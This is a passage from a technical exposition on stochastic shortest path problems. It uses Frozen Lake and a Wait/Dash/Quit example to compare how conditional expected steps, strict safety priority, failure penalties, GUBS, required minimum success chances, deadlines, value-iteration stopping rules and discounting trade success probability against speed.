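Coin tosses do not help in the original problem either, because the reweighted MDP always has a quickest strategy that is memoryless and deterministic. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) shows more generally that if ordered objectives have finite averages under every strategy and an optimal strategy exists, then some optimal strategy uses no coin tosses. This can fail when the averages may be infinite.

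Busatto-Gaston and colleagues suggest that one might also find the quickest safest strategy as a *bias-optimal* strategy in a slightly modified MDP. Such a strategy has the highest long-run average reward and, among all strategies that do, collects the most reward along the way. A short calculation supports the idea. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every time step from its arrival at the goal onwards, and 0 otherwise. Its long-run average reward is then its chance of success. The bias adds up how far the expected reward at each time $t$ falls short of that average:

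$$\sum_{t\ge0}\big[\mathbb{P}(T\le t)-\mathbb{P}(T<\infty)\big]=-\,\mathbb{P}(T<\infty)\;\mathbb{E}[\,T\mid T<\infty\,].$$

Among strategies with the same chance of success, the one with the highest bias therefore has the fewest conditional expected steps. On the 4x4 lake, that strategy has a bias of $-\tfrac{14}{17}\times 49.0$, about $-40.3$. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that this approach does not work for other pairs of objectives, which is a reason to prefer reweighting.

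Software support is still partial. According to Storm's *Releases*, version 1.7.0 added a command-line option for lexicographic objectives, but the entry does not mention conditional expected steps. In 2023, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues knew of no probabilistic model checker that offered the combination directly.

A second objective can measure something other than a property of a run, such as how well a strategy withstands disturbances. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) ask how often disturbances would have to override the agent's chosen action to bring its chance of success down to a required minimum or below. In their example, a drone can fly close to some trees, where a gust of wind could make it crash, or take a longer route that leaves room for it to be blown off course. Among the strategies that meet the required minimum, they look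 for the one that takes the most disturbances to break. Reweighting by $V$ does not find this strategy, because the disturbances are not part of the original model. But for a given memoryless strategy, the smallest average number of disturbances that breaks it can be found by solving another stochastic shortest path problem, in which each disturbance counts as 1 and every other move counts as 0.

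## Giving up some chance of success for speed

The quickest of the safest strategies may still be too slow for someone who will accept a small risk. On the 8x8 lake with a success rate of 0.99, the 14-step shortcut wins at least 87% of games, and each of the remaining 13 percentage points takes more than 200 extra steps. Reweighting produces no strategies between the shortcut and certain success, because it deletes every move that lowers the best chance. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing among the strategies in between. The rules differ in how much delay they allow for a gain in safety.

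### Wait, Dash or Quit

A single cell is enough to compare the rules. Suppose the agent stands beside the goal, with a hole close by, and has three moves:

- Wait takes it to the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- Dash takes it to the goal with probability 0.95 and otherwise into the hole.
- Quit takes it into the hole.

The Wait action is like repeatedly trying to move away from a hole until the agent slips the right way. An agent that always waits is certain to win but needs 100 steps on average. An agent that dashes wins with probability 0.95, and its game ends in 1 step. Quit also ends the game in 1 step but never wins.

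The agent can also mix the moves. Suppose it tosses a biased coin at the start, and with probability $w$ it waits for as long as it takes, and otherwise it dashes. If we count the steps of every game up to the goal or the hole, then

$$\text{chance}=0.95+0.05\,w,\qquad \text{average steps}=1+99\,w.$$

The chance of success and the average number of steps both increase linearly with $w$, so on a graph of chance against steps the mixtures lie on the straight line between Dash and Wait. Going from Dash to Wait takes 99 extra steps and adds 5 percentage points, or 19.8 steps per point. With $w=0.6$, the agent wins 98% of games and takes 60.4 steps on average.

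The agent can get the same rate without flipping a coin. If it waits once and then dashes, its chance of success rises from 95% to 95.05%, and its average time rises from 1 step to 1.99. If it waits up to 92 times before it dashes, it succeeds 98.02% of the time and takes 60.7 steps on average, which is the same gain per extra step.

### Winning quickly or not at all

Conditional expected steps are not enough to choose between policies, as the three-cell lake example showed. An agent that waits once and then quits wins 1% of games, and every win takes 1 step. Dash wins 95% of games and also averages 1 step when it succeeds, so the two rank equally on this measure. If Dash took two steps, the agent that wins 1% of games would rank higher.

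The same thing happens on the standard 4x4 lake. A win there takes at least 6 steps, and an agent can bring the average length of its wins down to exactly 6. It follows a shortest path, and once a slip makes a 6-step win impossible, it makes sure that it never reaches the goal. The best strategy of this kind wins 1 game in 243.

Once a game has lasted longer than the average win, winning it would raise the average time to win. The agent therefore gets a better score by losing on purpose.

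The criterion is also hard to compute in general. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) studies the opposite problem, maximizing the average reward over successful runs. This is useful for worst-case questions, such as how long a program may run if it eventually stops. In the paper's main example, half of all runs collect a reward of $r$ and go straight to the goal. The other half reach a state with two actions. The safe action leads to the goal and earns nothing. The gamble earns 1, and then the run either fails or returns to the same state, each with probability 1/2.

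If $r=10$, always playing safe gives an average of 5 over the successful runs. Always gambling gives 10, because every run that gambles forever fails and so isn't counted in the average. The best strategy gambles 12 times and then plays safe, which gives an average just above 10. In general, the best number of gambles is $r+2$.

So a memoryless strategy is not enough, and the agent needs a counter. The number it must count to also depends on $r$, a reward on a branch that it can no longer reach. A program therefore cannot find the best action from only the agent's past and what may still happen to it. The counter can also be very large, since a reward of a billion takes only ten digits to write in a model.

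Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the highest average exceeds a given number is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Their algorithm takes exponential time, whereas ordinary expected costs can be computed in polynomial time. They find the lowest average for models without loops by reversing the sign of every reward, and leave models with loops to later work.

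Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, allow positive and negative weights in the same model. The best strategy may then need infinite memory, and the best average may be irrational, although a program can approximate it in exponential time. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) shows that comparing the best conditional average with a given number is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. The Positivity problem is to decide whether every term of a sequence is non-negative when each term is a fixed combination of the ones before it, as in the Fibonacci sequence.

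Other simple averages do no better on the example. Piribauer and Baier also study partial expectations, which count every failed run as 0. This makes sense for collecting rewards, but when fewer steps are better, Quit gets a perfect score of 0. Counting the steps until a run ends in any way favors falling in, as it did on the three-cell lake, so a two-step dash would lose to Quit.

### Putting the best chance first

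One remedy is to maximize the chance of reaching the goal first and use the average cost of successful runs only to break ties. Teichteil-Königsbuch calls this problem S3P, for "stochastic safest and shortest path", and Kolobov and colleagues call their version iSSPUDE, a stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty for entering one. The two differ slightly in that only iSSPUDE requires the cost of a run that can never reach the goal to grow without limit. Under both, Wait is the best choice in the example because only Wait reaches the goal with probability 1.

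*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) keeps the same priority but breaks ties differently. Its rule, MCMP ("min-cost given max-prob"), averages cost over all runs, counting each run's cost until it reaches the goal or becomes hopeless. A run is hopeless once the agent's strategy has no chance of reaching the goal from the current state. Like S3P, MCMP chooses Wait.

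The two rules differ in how they rank equally safe strategies. In the earlier example, S3P ranks route A above route B because route A's successful runs are quicker. MCMP ranks route B higher because it counts the steps an agent takes on route A's long detour, where the agent still has a 1% chance of success.

In 2012, Teichteil-Königsbuch complained that an existing method took the costs of failed runs into account "uselessly (and regrettably)". Five years later he co-authored MCMP, which counts many of those costs but not all. For example, if the detour were hopeless from its first cell, MCMP would ignore its 100 steps, although the agent would still have to walk them.

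MCMP is also faster to compute. Trevizan and colleagues report that their methods ran up to ten times as fast as the best earlier ones.

### The objection to strict priority

Under rules that maximize the chance of success first, no time saving justifies even a slightly lower chance. If Dash succeeded with probability 0.999999 and Wait took a million steps on average, S3P, iSSPUDE and MCMP would all still select Wait.

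This is Freire and Delgado's main objection in *GUBS* (2017). They prove that for any delay, however long, and any gain in the chance of success, however small, there is a problem in which strict priority accepts that delay for that gain. The proof uses a choice like the one between Wait and Dash. One action is certain to succeed but takes a very long time, and the other takes one step and almost always succeeds.

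In their example, a person wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is perfectly safe, but the person can also walk part of the way there and swim across. Each stroke carries the swimmer forward with probability 0.8 and one metre downstream with probability 0.2. If the chance of success takes strict priority over speed, the person has to use the bridge.

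The walk may add very little safety. By a rough calculation, if the river is five strokes wide, a swimmer who enters 50 metres above the waterfall has a less than one in $10^{29}$ chance of drowning. Under the rule, the swimmer must walk almost 10,000 metres to remove that risk.

The example is a fair test of the rule, but it assumes the model is known exactly. Nobody knows a real river's current well enough to state a risk of one in $10^{29}$, and errors in the model would matter far more than the difference between the two plans.

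### A price for each failure

The fixed penalty $D$ that Kolobov and colleagues charge for each failure does permit a trade. With $D$ measured in steps, the program minimises

$$\text{average steps}+D\times\text{chance of failure}.$$

Wait costs 100 under this rule and Dash costs $1+0.05D$. The two are equal at

$$D=\frac{99}{0.05}=1980,$$

so Wait wins if the penalty is above 1,980 steps and Dash wins if it is below. This is the same rate as before, since 19.8 steps per percentage point comes to 1,980 steps for a whole game.

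Sometimes it is clear how much a failure would cost. Kolobov and colleagues describe a music fan who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get the fan there in time. A scheduled flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive late. The scheduled flight is the sensible choice because missing the concert would cost the fan no more than the price of the ticket.

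If the penalty applies only in dead ends, a state from which the agent can still reach the goal can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose the penalty $D$ is 100, and the only move from some state costs 1.01 and reaches the goal with probability 0.01, but otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is $1.01+0.99\times100=100.01$. Raising the penalty does not help, because one can build such a state for any penalty. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and incur $D$, so no state has a higher expected cost than a dead end.

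A mixture of Wait and Dash never beats both under this rule, because its total is an average of their totals. At a penalty of 1,979 the agent dashes and loses 5% of games, and at 1,981 it waits and loses none. At exactly 1,980 all the mixtures tie and the program may return any of them, so no penalty reliably gives a success rate of 98%.

Kolobov and colleagues give a more extreme example of a tie. One action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of 4 for failure, both have an expected cost of 3, so the program may return either a strategy that always succeeds or one that fails half the time.

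A penalty large enough for one lake may also be too small for another. Freire and Delgado prove that for every fixed penalty there is a problem in which the rule selects the less safe strategy. For example, if Wait succeeded only once in 10,000 steps, the agent would choose it only if the penalty exceeded 199,980. This is a defect if the user wants the best chance of success however long it takes and treats the penalty as a technical device, but not if the penalty is the user's real loss from a failure. Someone who loses the equivalent of 2,000 steps in a failed game should not wait 10,000 steps to avoid a 5% risk.

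Large penalties need not slow the computation much. Kolobov and colleagues took 21 benchmark problems where a penalty of 500 had produced the safest strategies and raised the penalty to 500 million. Their program took at most 1.5 times as long. It relied on methods that immediately recognise most dead ends. Without such methods, a program may raise its estimate for a dead end by only 1 in each round, so it would need 500 million rounds to reach a penalty of 500 million. When the researchers switched the methods off, running times rose by orders of magnitude.

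### A bonus for reaching the goal

GUBS, short for "goals with utility-based semantics", is the alternative that Freire and Delgado propose. It gives each run a score, or utility:

$$U=u(C)+\begin{cases}K & \text{if the run reaches the goal}\\ 0 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of the run, $u$ is a function that falls as the cost rises, and $K$ is a bonus for success. The program maximises the average score. $u$ has to stay between two fixed limits, and if $K$ is greater than the distance between them, every successful run scores higher than every failed one.

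In their experiments Freire and Delgado use $u(C)=e^{-0.1\,C}$, which falls from 1 towards 0. If a fallen agent goes on paying for steps forever, its score is 0. Dash then has an average score of

$$0.95\,(e^{-0.1}+K)\approx 0.860+0.95K,$$

and always waiting has about $0.087+K$. An agent in the example therefore waits if $K$ is above about 15.5 and dashes if it is below.

The choice also depends on how many steps the agent has already taken. With $K=10$, an agent that starts in this cell dashes, but one that has taken 5 steps to get there waits. The function $u$ flattens out, so each further step matters less to an agent that is already late, while the bonus for winning stays the same. People who are running late usually do the opposite. The agent's behavior follows from the exponential function, not from the idea of a bonus.

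A GUBS strategy is therefore not memoryless in general. The algorithm treats each combination of a state and the total cost so far as a separate state, which can make the model much larger. Later versions use the exponential function throughout and calculate a total cost beyond which the strategy no longer changes, so they need only finitely many combinations.

The main advantage of GUBS is a guarantee that does not depend on the lake. If $u$ ranges from 0 to 1, a strategy with chance $P'$ can beat one with a higher chance $P$ only if

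$$\frac{P'}{P}>\frac{K}{K+1}.$$

With $K=1$, the chosen strategy has at least half the best possible chance of reaching the goal. With $K=89$, a strategy that succeeds with probability 0.89 is never chosen over one that succeeds with probability 0.90, however long each takes. No penalty gives a guarantee like this for all problems.

But the guarantee brings back part of the problem that GUBS was meant to solve. Strict priority accepts any delay for any gain in the chance of success, and GUBS still accepts any delay if the gain is large enough. With $K=19$, Dash can never beat Wait, because 0.95 is exactly 19/20, so the agent would wait even if that took a million steps.

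Freire and Delgado tested their rule on a river 5 cells wide and 100 cells long. The agent starts near the waterfall and must reach the opposite bank. Crossing by the bridge at the far end always succeeds and takes 201 steps. In the water, the current carries the agent downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 at each step.

With $K=1$, the GUBS strategy reached the goal with probability above 0.96 for all three currents, although the theorem guarantees only 0.5. A further comparison used 83 values of $K$ and 72 penalties between 1 and 10,000. In the two weaker currents, GUBS and the penalty rule gave about the same chance of reaching the goal for the same average cost. In the strongest current, GUBS gave a lower chance than the penalty rule at equal cost.

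The result is less surprising given that the penalty rule minimises a combination of the chance of failure and the average cost, the same two quantities the graph compares. GUBS maximises a quantity that, when $u$ is curved, also depends on how much the cost varies from run to run. When Freire and Delgado made $u$ flatter by replacing the 0.1 with smaller numbers, the gap narrowed.

### A required minimum

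A user can also set the lowest acceptable chance of success and ask for the fewest steps on average. A linear program can solve this problem by minimising a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. Its unknowns are the average number of times per game that the agent makes each move in each cell.

In the example, let $x_W$ be the average number of waits and $x_D$ the average number of dashes. Quit does not help here and can be left out. Every game ends with either a successful wait or a dash, so for a minimum of 98% the program solves

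$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & x_W+x_D\\
\text{subject to}\quad & 0.01\,x_W+x_D=1\\
& 0.01\,x_W+0.95\,x_D\ge 0.98.
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $x_W=60$ and $x_D=0.4$, an average of 60.4 steps in total. The agent can get these averages by dashing with probability $0.4/60.4$, or 1 in 151, at every step. Dashing this way is a third way to reach the same point as the coin toss at the start.

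For a larger lake, the calculation has one unknown for each move in each cell and one balance equation for each cell, which states that the agent leaves the cell as often as it enters. Because the chance of success adds only one more condition, the agent has to choose randomly between two moves in at most one cell.

Solving the program for every possible minimum gives the full trade-off curve. It consists of straight pieces that get steeper as the chance approaches its maximum. The corners are strategies without coin tosses, and the slope of each piece is the number of extra steps needed there to raise the chance by one percentage point. A penalty selects a corner unless it exactly matches one of the slopes, while a required minimum can select any point. In 2012 Kolobov and colleagues considered such curves impractical because of the computing power they require, but a user who has already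 chosen a minimum needs only one point.

A minimum chance of success can also encourage the agent to fail. Suppose the user requires at least 90% and counts steps as MCMP does, adding no more once a run is hopeless. The agent could dash in every game and win 95% of them. By this count, it does slightly better if it dashes in 18 games out of 19 and gives up at once in the other. Its chance of success drops to exactly 90%, and it saves about a twentieth of a step on average.

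Counting only successful runs makes this worse. Suppose Dash is not available and the user tolerates 5% failures. The agent waits up to 299 times and then quits. Quitting removes the slowest wins, which lowers the average over successful games from 100 steps to about 84 without making any win come sooner.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, applies a minimum of this kind to a simulated robot, because strategies that minimise the chance of failure can be too conservative. The robot crosses a walled square to reach a goal behind two obstacles, and its steering has a random error. It can take a wide detour to the right of one obstacle or a shorter, riskier path to the left. Otsubo compared the safest strategies with strategies that may fail up to 5% of the time, in 100,000 simulated runs each:

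| | Average cost of successful runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Safest, cost of successful runs only | 19.34 | 9 |
| Safest, cost of all runs until hopeless | 19.32 | 12 |
| Up to 5% failures, successful runs only | 16.10 | 3,014 |
| Up to 5% failures, all runs until hopeless | 16.11 | 3,014 |

The permitted risk made a large difference here, but the choice between the two ways of counting costs made almost none. The robot failed in only 3% of runs, less than it was allowed, partly because the method overestimates the chance of failure. With its settings, it counts a win after 16 steps as about 1.6% of a failure.

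Counting failed runs did matter when Otsubo raised the cost of each step after hitting the wall from 1 to 100. The strategy that takes failed runs into account then stopped hitting the wall. The change does not affect an average over successful runs, because those runs contain no collisions. That average is also harder to minimise under a limit on failures, since the robot has to track each run's cost so far, which is unnecessary with the average that includes failed runs.

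In their 2026 work on resilient strategies, Grover and colleagues also set a required chance of success and count the disturbances needed to push a strategy below it. In one small example, the chance of reaching the goal has to stay above 0.4. A single disturbance is not enough to break the strategy, so the worst-case count is 2. The average count is only 1.1, because an opponent can disturb the agent once for certain and a second time with probability 0.2 if a particular state comes up. Randomizing the second disturbance allows averages between one and two, just as randomizing between Dash and Wait allows results between those of the two strategies. Grover and colleagues keep both measures because an average can hide rare runs in which very few disturbances are enough.

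### Who chooses the number

One practical argument for strict priority is that the user does not have to supply a number. Every rule that lets the user trade some chance of success for speed needs at least one, and somebody has to justify it. Kolobov and colleagues write that they know of no principled way to choose a penalty large enough to guarantee the best chance of success, although a guess usually works. GUBS needs a bonus and a function $u$. Anyone who sets a required minimum of 95% has to explain why they did not choose 96%.

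The results depend on the numbers, as three versions of the example show. The table uses a penalty of 2,000 steps, a GUBS bonus of 19 with the exponential function above, and a required minimum chance of success of 97%. Ties go to the safer option.

| Rule | Wait: 100 steps; Dash: 0.95 | Wait: 1,000,000 steps; Dash: 0.95 | Wait: 100 steps; Dash: 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance first | Wait | Wait | Wait |
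| Penalty | Wait | Dash | Dash |
| GUBS | Wait | Wait | Dash |
| Required minimum | Wait in 40% of games | Wait in 40% of games | Dash |

Of these rules, only the penalty responds to the length of the wait in the second version. The agent with a required minimum chance of success takes about 400,000 steps on average there, because its user set that minimum in advance without knowing how many steps it would take to meet.

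Strict priority for the chance of success doesn't really avoid putting a number on how bad failure is, because it in effect sets that number to infinity. Climbers on Mount Everest, the example Kolobov and colleagues use to motivate the rule, don't act as if failure were infinitely bad, though many people would say it should be treated that way. They accept some risk of death by going at all, and few would wait on the mountain for years to reduce it by one in a million.

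The trade-off curve lets users see how much chance of success they would give up for speed before they choose a strategy. In Otsubo's experiment, the faster strategy saves 3.24 units of cost per successful run but causes about 3,000 more collisions in 100,000 runs, a saving of roughly 108 units for each additional collision. An operator who thinks a collision does more damage than that should keep the robot on the long detour, and can decide this without knowing the exact damage.

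## Deadlines and discounting

A user who has seen the trade-off curve can deliberately choose how much safety the agent gives up for speed. Many designers set this trade-off without showing anyone the curve, by limiting the number of steps or making a win worth less the later it comes. They often do so without having thought about the trade-off.

### The best chance within a deadline

Let $V_n(s)$ be the best chance of reaching the goal from state $s$ within $n$ steps. With no steps left, the agent has won only if it is already on the goal, so $V_0$ is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. With $n$ steps left, the agent makes one move and then has $n-1$ left:

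$$V_n(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V_{n-1}(s').$$

A program works backwards from the deadline, computing $V_1$ from $V_0$, then $V_2$ from $V_1$, and so on. It records the best move for each cell and each number of steps left.

In the example with Wait (which succeeds with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing) and Dash (which succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends in the hole), Dash is clearly better with one step left. With two steps left, the agent can wait once and then dash, which wins with probability $0.01+0.99\times0.95=0.9505$. Waiting first is also better with any larger number of steps left. With 100 steps, the best plan is therefore to wait up to 99 times and dash on the last step, which succeeds with probability

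$$1-0.05\times0.99^{99}\approx0.982.$$

An agent that only waits runs out of time in 37% of games.

The best plan takes 63.4 steps on average, which is 19.8 more steps than dashing at once for each percentage point it adds to the chance of success. Someone who would accept only 5 extra steps per percentage point should dash at once. A deadline can't represent this preference because it gives no benefit for finishing sooner within the first 100 steps and no credit for a win on step 101.

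The best move can also depend on the time left on the standard 4x4 lake. In cell 2, on the top row, the safest move is up, which keeps the agent away from cell 6, which lies between two holes. With four steps left, the agent cannot win by pressing up, because the only route short enough goes down through cell 6. Any other move gives it a 1 in 81 chance. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, compare this to basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the last seconds of a game.

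A strategy for a deadline is memoryless if the state includes the number of steps left. This also removes loops, since an agent that presses up in the start cell and stays there is in a new state, with one step fewer left. No state can repeat, so a single backward pass solves the problem, and an agent that always picks a best move cannot get stuck. Steinmetz and colleagues use the same idea for planning with a limited budget, where every action with a positive cost reduces the remaining budget.

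The disadvantage is that the table grows with the deadline. For a 16-cell lake, it has at most 1,600 entries when the deadline is 100 steps, but up to 16 trillion when the deadline is a trillion steps. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, prove that computing a best strategy for a given deadline is EXPTIME-complete when the deadline is written in binary, where a trillion takes only 40 digits. No algorithm can therefore do it in time polynomial in the length of the input.

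### Pass marks that nobody could reach

For several years, OpenAI's gym package set its pass marks for Frozen Lake above the best possible scores. A pass mark is the average score at which a learning program counts as having solved the game, and it was 0.78 on the 4x4 lake and 0.99 on the 8x8 lake. GitHub's *FrozenLake* (2021), the record of pull request 2205, shows how a user corrected the marks. The user's code runs the backward calculation for the limits of 100 and 200 steps and prints the best chance of reaching the goal from the start cell.

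| Lake | Old pass mark | Best chance within the limit | Best chance without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x4 | 0.78 | about 0.74 in 100 steps | 14/17, about 0.82 |
| 8x8 | 0.99 | about 0.91 in 200 steps | 1 |

Without a time limit, an agent could reach both old marks. The limit lowers the best chance of reaching the goal by about 8 percentage points on the small lake and 9 on the large one. An agent with unlimited time can be certain of crossing the large lake, so every failure there under the best 200-step strategy is due to the limit. The agent either runs out of time or takes a risk to avoid running out.

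The demo won 77 and 70 games in its two batches of 100. Its total of 147 wins in 200 games is almost exactly the average for the best 100-step strategy, so the figure of 0.74 also explains most of the demo's shortfall.

### When value iteration should stop

Value iteration performs the same calculation, and its $n$-th round gives $V_n$. A program that uses it to find the best chance without a deadline therefore computes the best chance with deadline $n$, and needs a rule for when $n is large enough. If the safest strategies are slow, it needs many rounds.

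The usual rule is to stop when the values barely change from one round to the next, but this can give the wrong strategy as well as the wrong value. Suppose the agent must commit at the start to either dashing at once or moving to a spot where it can only wait. After $n$ rounds, the program's value for the waiting spot is $1-0.99^n$. If the program stops when no value changes by more than 0.001, it stops after 231 rounds, when the waiting spot's value is 0.902. Dashing has a value of 0.95, so the program chooses dashing, although waiting is certain to succeed eventually. About 70 more rounds would have reversed the choice.

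*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports errors like this in PRISM and Storm, which both used value iteration by default. In a small model where the best chance of reaching the goal is 0.75, both programs returned 0.7248 when asked for a precision of one in a million. That error is about 25,000 times the requested precision. With a precision of one in 100 million, the result was 0.7497, still off by about 0.0003.

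According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, standard value iteration in popular tools had no sound stopping rule until about 2014. Researchers then found one using *interval iteration*, which computes lower and upper bounds side by side and can stop once they are close enough. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

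Interval iteration gives a reliable answer but can be slow. On the model where the usual rule had failed, PRISM and Storm each needed roughly 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen's own method bounds the share of runs still undecided after $k$ steps that will eventually succeed. In a model without choices, it computes, for each starting state, the share of already decided runs that succeeded. The smallest and largest of these shares bound the success rate of the undecided runs.

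If an agent always waits, every decided run succeeds, so both bounds equal the true answer, 1, after the first round. Interval iteration needs 1,306 rounds for the same agent at a precision of one in a million, because its lower bound rises by only a hundredth of the remaining distance to 1 each round. The gain is smaller on real models, averaging about 20% in Quatmann and Katoen's experiments.

For all these versions, the number of updates needed can still grow exponentially with the number of states. Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025), in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, reduce that number for models without choices. Their program guesses the value of one state and treats it as an end state with the guess as its payoff. It then solves the rest of the model and updates the guessed state once. The guess was too low if the update raises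 it and too high if the update lowers it.

For an agent that always waits, updating a guess of $x$ gives $0.01+0.99x$. This is higher than $x$ for every guess below 1, so one update shows that a guess of 0.9 or 0.999 is wrong.

The program chooses which states' values to guess by the states' distance from the end of the game. In a model with 10,000 states, it guesses at most 900 values, after which every state is within 100 moves of one with a known or guessed value. Both limits grow with the square root of the number of states, $N$, so the number of updates grows roughly exponentially in $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$.

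The proof does not cover MDPs, where the distances depend on a best strategy that the program has not yet computed. Chatterjee and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for MDPs after a polynomial-time preparation step. They built a practical version for MDPs in Storm and compared it with three earlier methods on 474 benchmark problems. It was the fastest on 86 of them, by an average factor of at least 1.27. An earlier method was fastest on 83, by a smaller margin. On the rest, the methods were all very fast or about equally fast.

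Linear programming can also compute the best chance in polynomial time, but value iteration is simpler and uses less memory, so most tools use it instead. A user who only needs to know whether the best chance reaches some required minimum can often stop early, as soon as the lower bound passes the minimum or the upper bound falls below it. Steinmetz and colleagues report that stopping this way let their planners solve 7 to 8% more of the test problems.

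### Discounting as a risk of being stopped

In Gymnasium, the agent observes only the number of its cell, not how many steps are left, so it cannot follow the best plan for a deadline unless it counts its own steps. In the example with 100 steps, the best strategy for an agent without a clock is to dash at random, with a chance of about 1 in 18 at each step. It wins 95.6% of games, compared with 98.2% for an agent that can detect when it has reached its last step.

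*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends including the remaining time in the agent's state. Without it, the agent can't distinguish states that differ only in the time left, so a deadline looks to the agent like some chance of the game ending at any moment.

A discount factor builds such a risk into the objective. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward of 1 at the goal, a win after $T$ steps is worth $\gamma^T$, which is also the probability of getting through $T$ steps if something stops the agent with probability $1-\gamma$ at each one. The discounted value of a strategy is therefore its chance of reaching the goal before being stopped:

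$$D_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T\,;\,T<\infty\big].$$

Chatterjee and colleagues interpret discounting in the same way in their 2009 work on reaching a target before a hazard. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish two uses of it. Sometimes the risk is real, as when an engine may fail or somebody may switch off a robot. More often the risk is artificial, and the designer adds the discount factor to make the problem easier to solve. A single discount factor may misrepresent even a real risk, because it makes the risk equal in every state.

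Discounting does simplify the calculation. Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by $\gamma$ or less. At $\gamma=0.99$, the error is never more than 99 times the last change, so a program can stop once that change is small enough. The equation also has only one solution. A value of 1 in every cell of the top row no longer solves it, because the discounted average after pressing up would be $\gamma$ instead of 1. An agent that stays on the top row forever scores 0, so it cannot tie with one that makes progress.

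Random stopping can lead to very different behavior from a fixed deadline of similar length. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the best plan in the example is to wait until the last step and then dash, which fails only about twice in a million games. With $\gamma=0.999$, the agent also gets about 1,000 steps on average, but its best strategy is to dash immediately. It cannot save Dash for the last step because any step could be its last. If it always waits, it is stopped before reaching the goal in about 9% of games, while Dash fails in only about 5%.

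### When the discount factor approaches 1

For any number of steps $t$,

$$1-(1-\gamma)t\;\le\;\gamma^t\;\le\;1-(1-\gamma)t+\tfrac12(1-\gamma)^2\,t(t-1).$$

If we average this over the successful runs and let $C$ be the chance of success and $L$ the conditional expected steps, we get

$$D_\gamma\approx C-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\,T\,;\,T<\infty\,]=C-(1-\gamma)\,C\,L.$$

The discounted value is thus approximately the chance of success minus $1-\gamma$ times the expected number of steps, with failed runs counted as zero steps. The error shrinks with the square of $1-\gamma$. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for games with a maximum length $H$, with an error of at most $\tfrac12(H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$.

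The formula shows how the discount factor trades wins against steps. Each step of a successful run subtracts $1-\gamma$ of a win, so a win is worth about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or about 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 at $\gamma=0.999$. As with conditional expected steps, the time spent on failed runs does not count.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discount for each extra step approaches zero. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) includes a proof that the best discounted value then approaches the best chance of reaching the target. While $\gamma$ is below 1, extra steps still reduce the value, so discounting can favor the faster of two routes that are equally likely to reach the target.

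A strategy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it has the highest discounted value for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. David Blackwell proposed looking for such strategies in 1962 and proved that every finite MDP has one. On a lake, a Blackwell-optimal strategy is always a quickest safest strategy. If another strategy had a higher chance of success, it would have a higher discounted value once $\gamma$ was close enough to 1, because the difference in $C$ stays the same while the reduction from discounting shrinks to zero. If another strategy had the same chance but fewer conditional expected steps, the second term would give it a higher value for $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

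Ayoub and colleagues prove this for games with a maximum length. The same argument works on a lake without a time limit. This is because at least one of the quickest safest strategies is memoryless, and a memoryless strategy has a finite average of $T^2$ over successful runs, which keeps the error term small.

The converse, that every quickest safest strategy is Blackwell-optimal, is not true in general, although their appendix states it. Suppose one strategy always reaches the goal in 10 steps and another takes 5 or 15 with equal probability. Both always succeed and average 10 steps, but the second has a higher discounted value at every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, because finishing 5 steps early adds more value than finishing 5 steps late removes. At $\gamma=0.9$, the values are 0.349 and 0.398.

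### How close to 1 is close enough

In the example, Dash has a discounted value of $0.95\gamma$. Always waiting has

$$\sum_{k\ge1}0.01\times0.99^{k-1}\gamma^k=\frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1-0.99\,\gamma}.$$

Wait is better only if

$$\gamma>\frac{0.94}{0.9405}\approx0.99947.$$

| Discount factor | Value of Dash | Value of Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.497 |
| 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.909 |
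| 0.9995 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| 0.9999 | 0.950 | 0.990 |

Even discount factors as close to 1 as 0.99 and 0.999 make the agent accept a 5% risk of falling into the hole. The threshold corresponds to a win worth 1,881 steps, close to the penalty of 1,980 steps at which Wait and Dash were equal before. The two figures differ slightly because discounting does not reduce a win's value in exact proportion to the number of steps.

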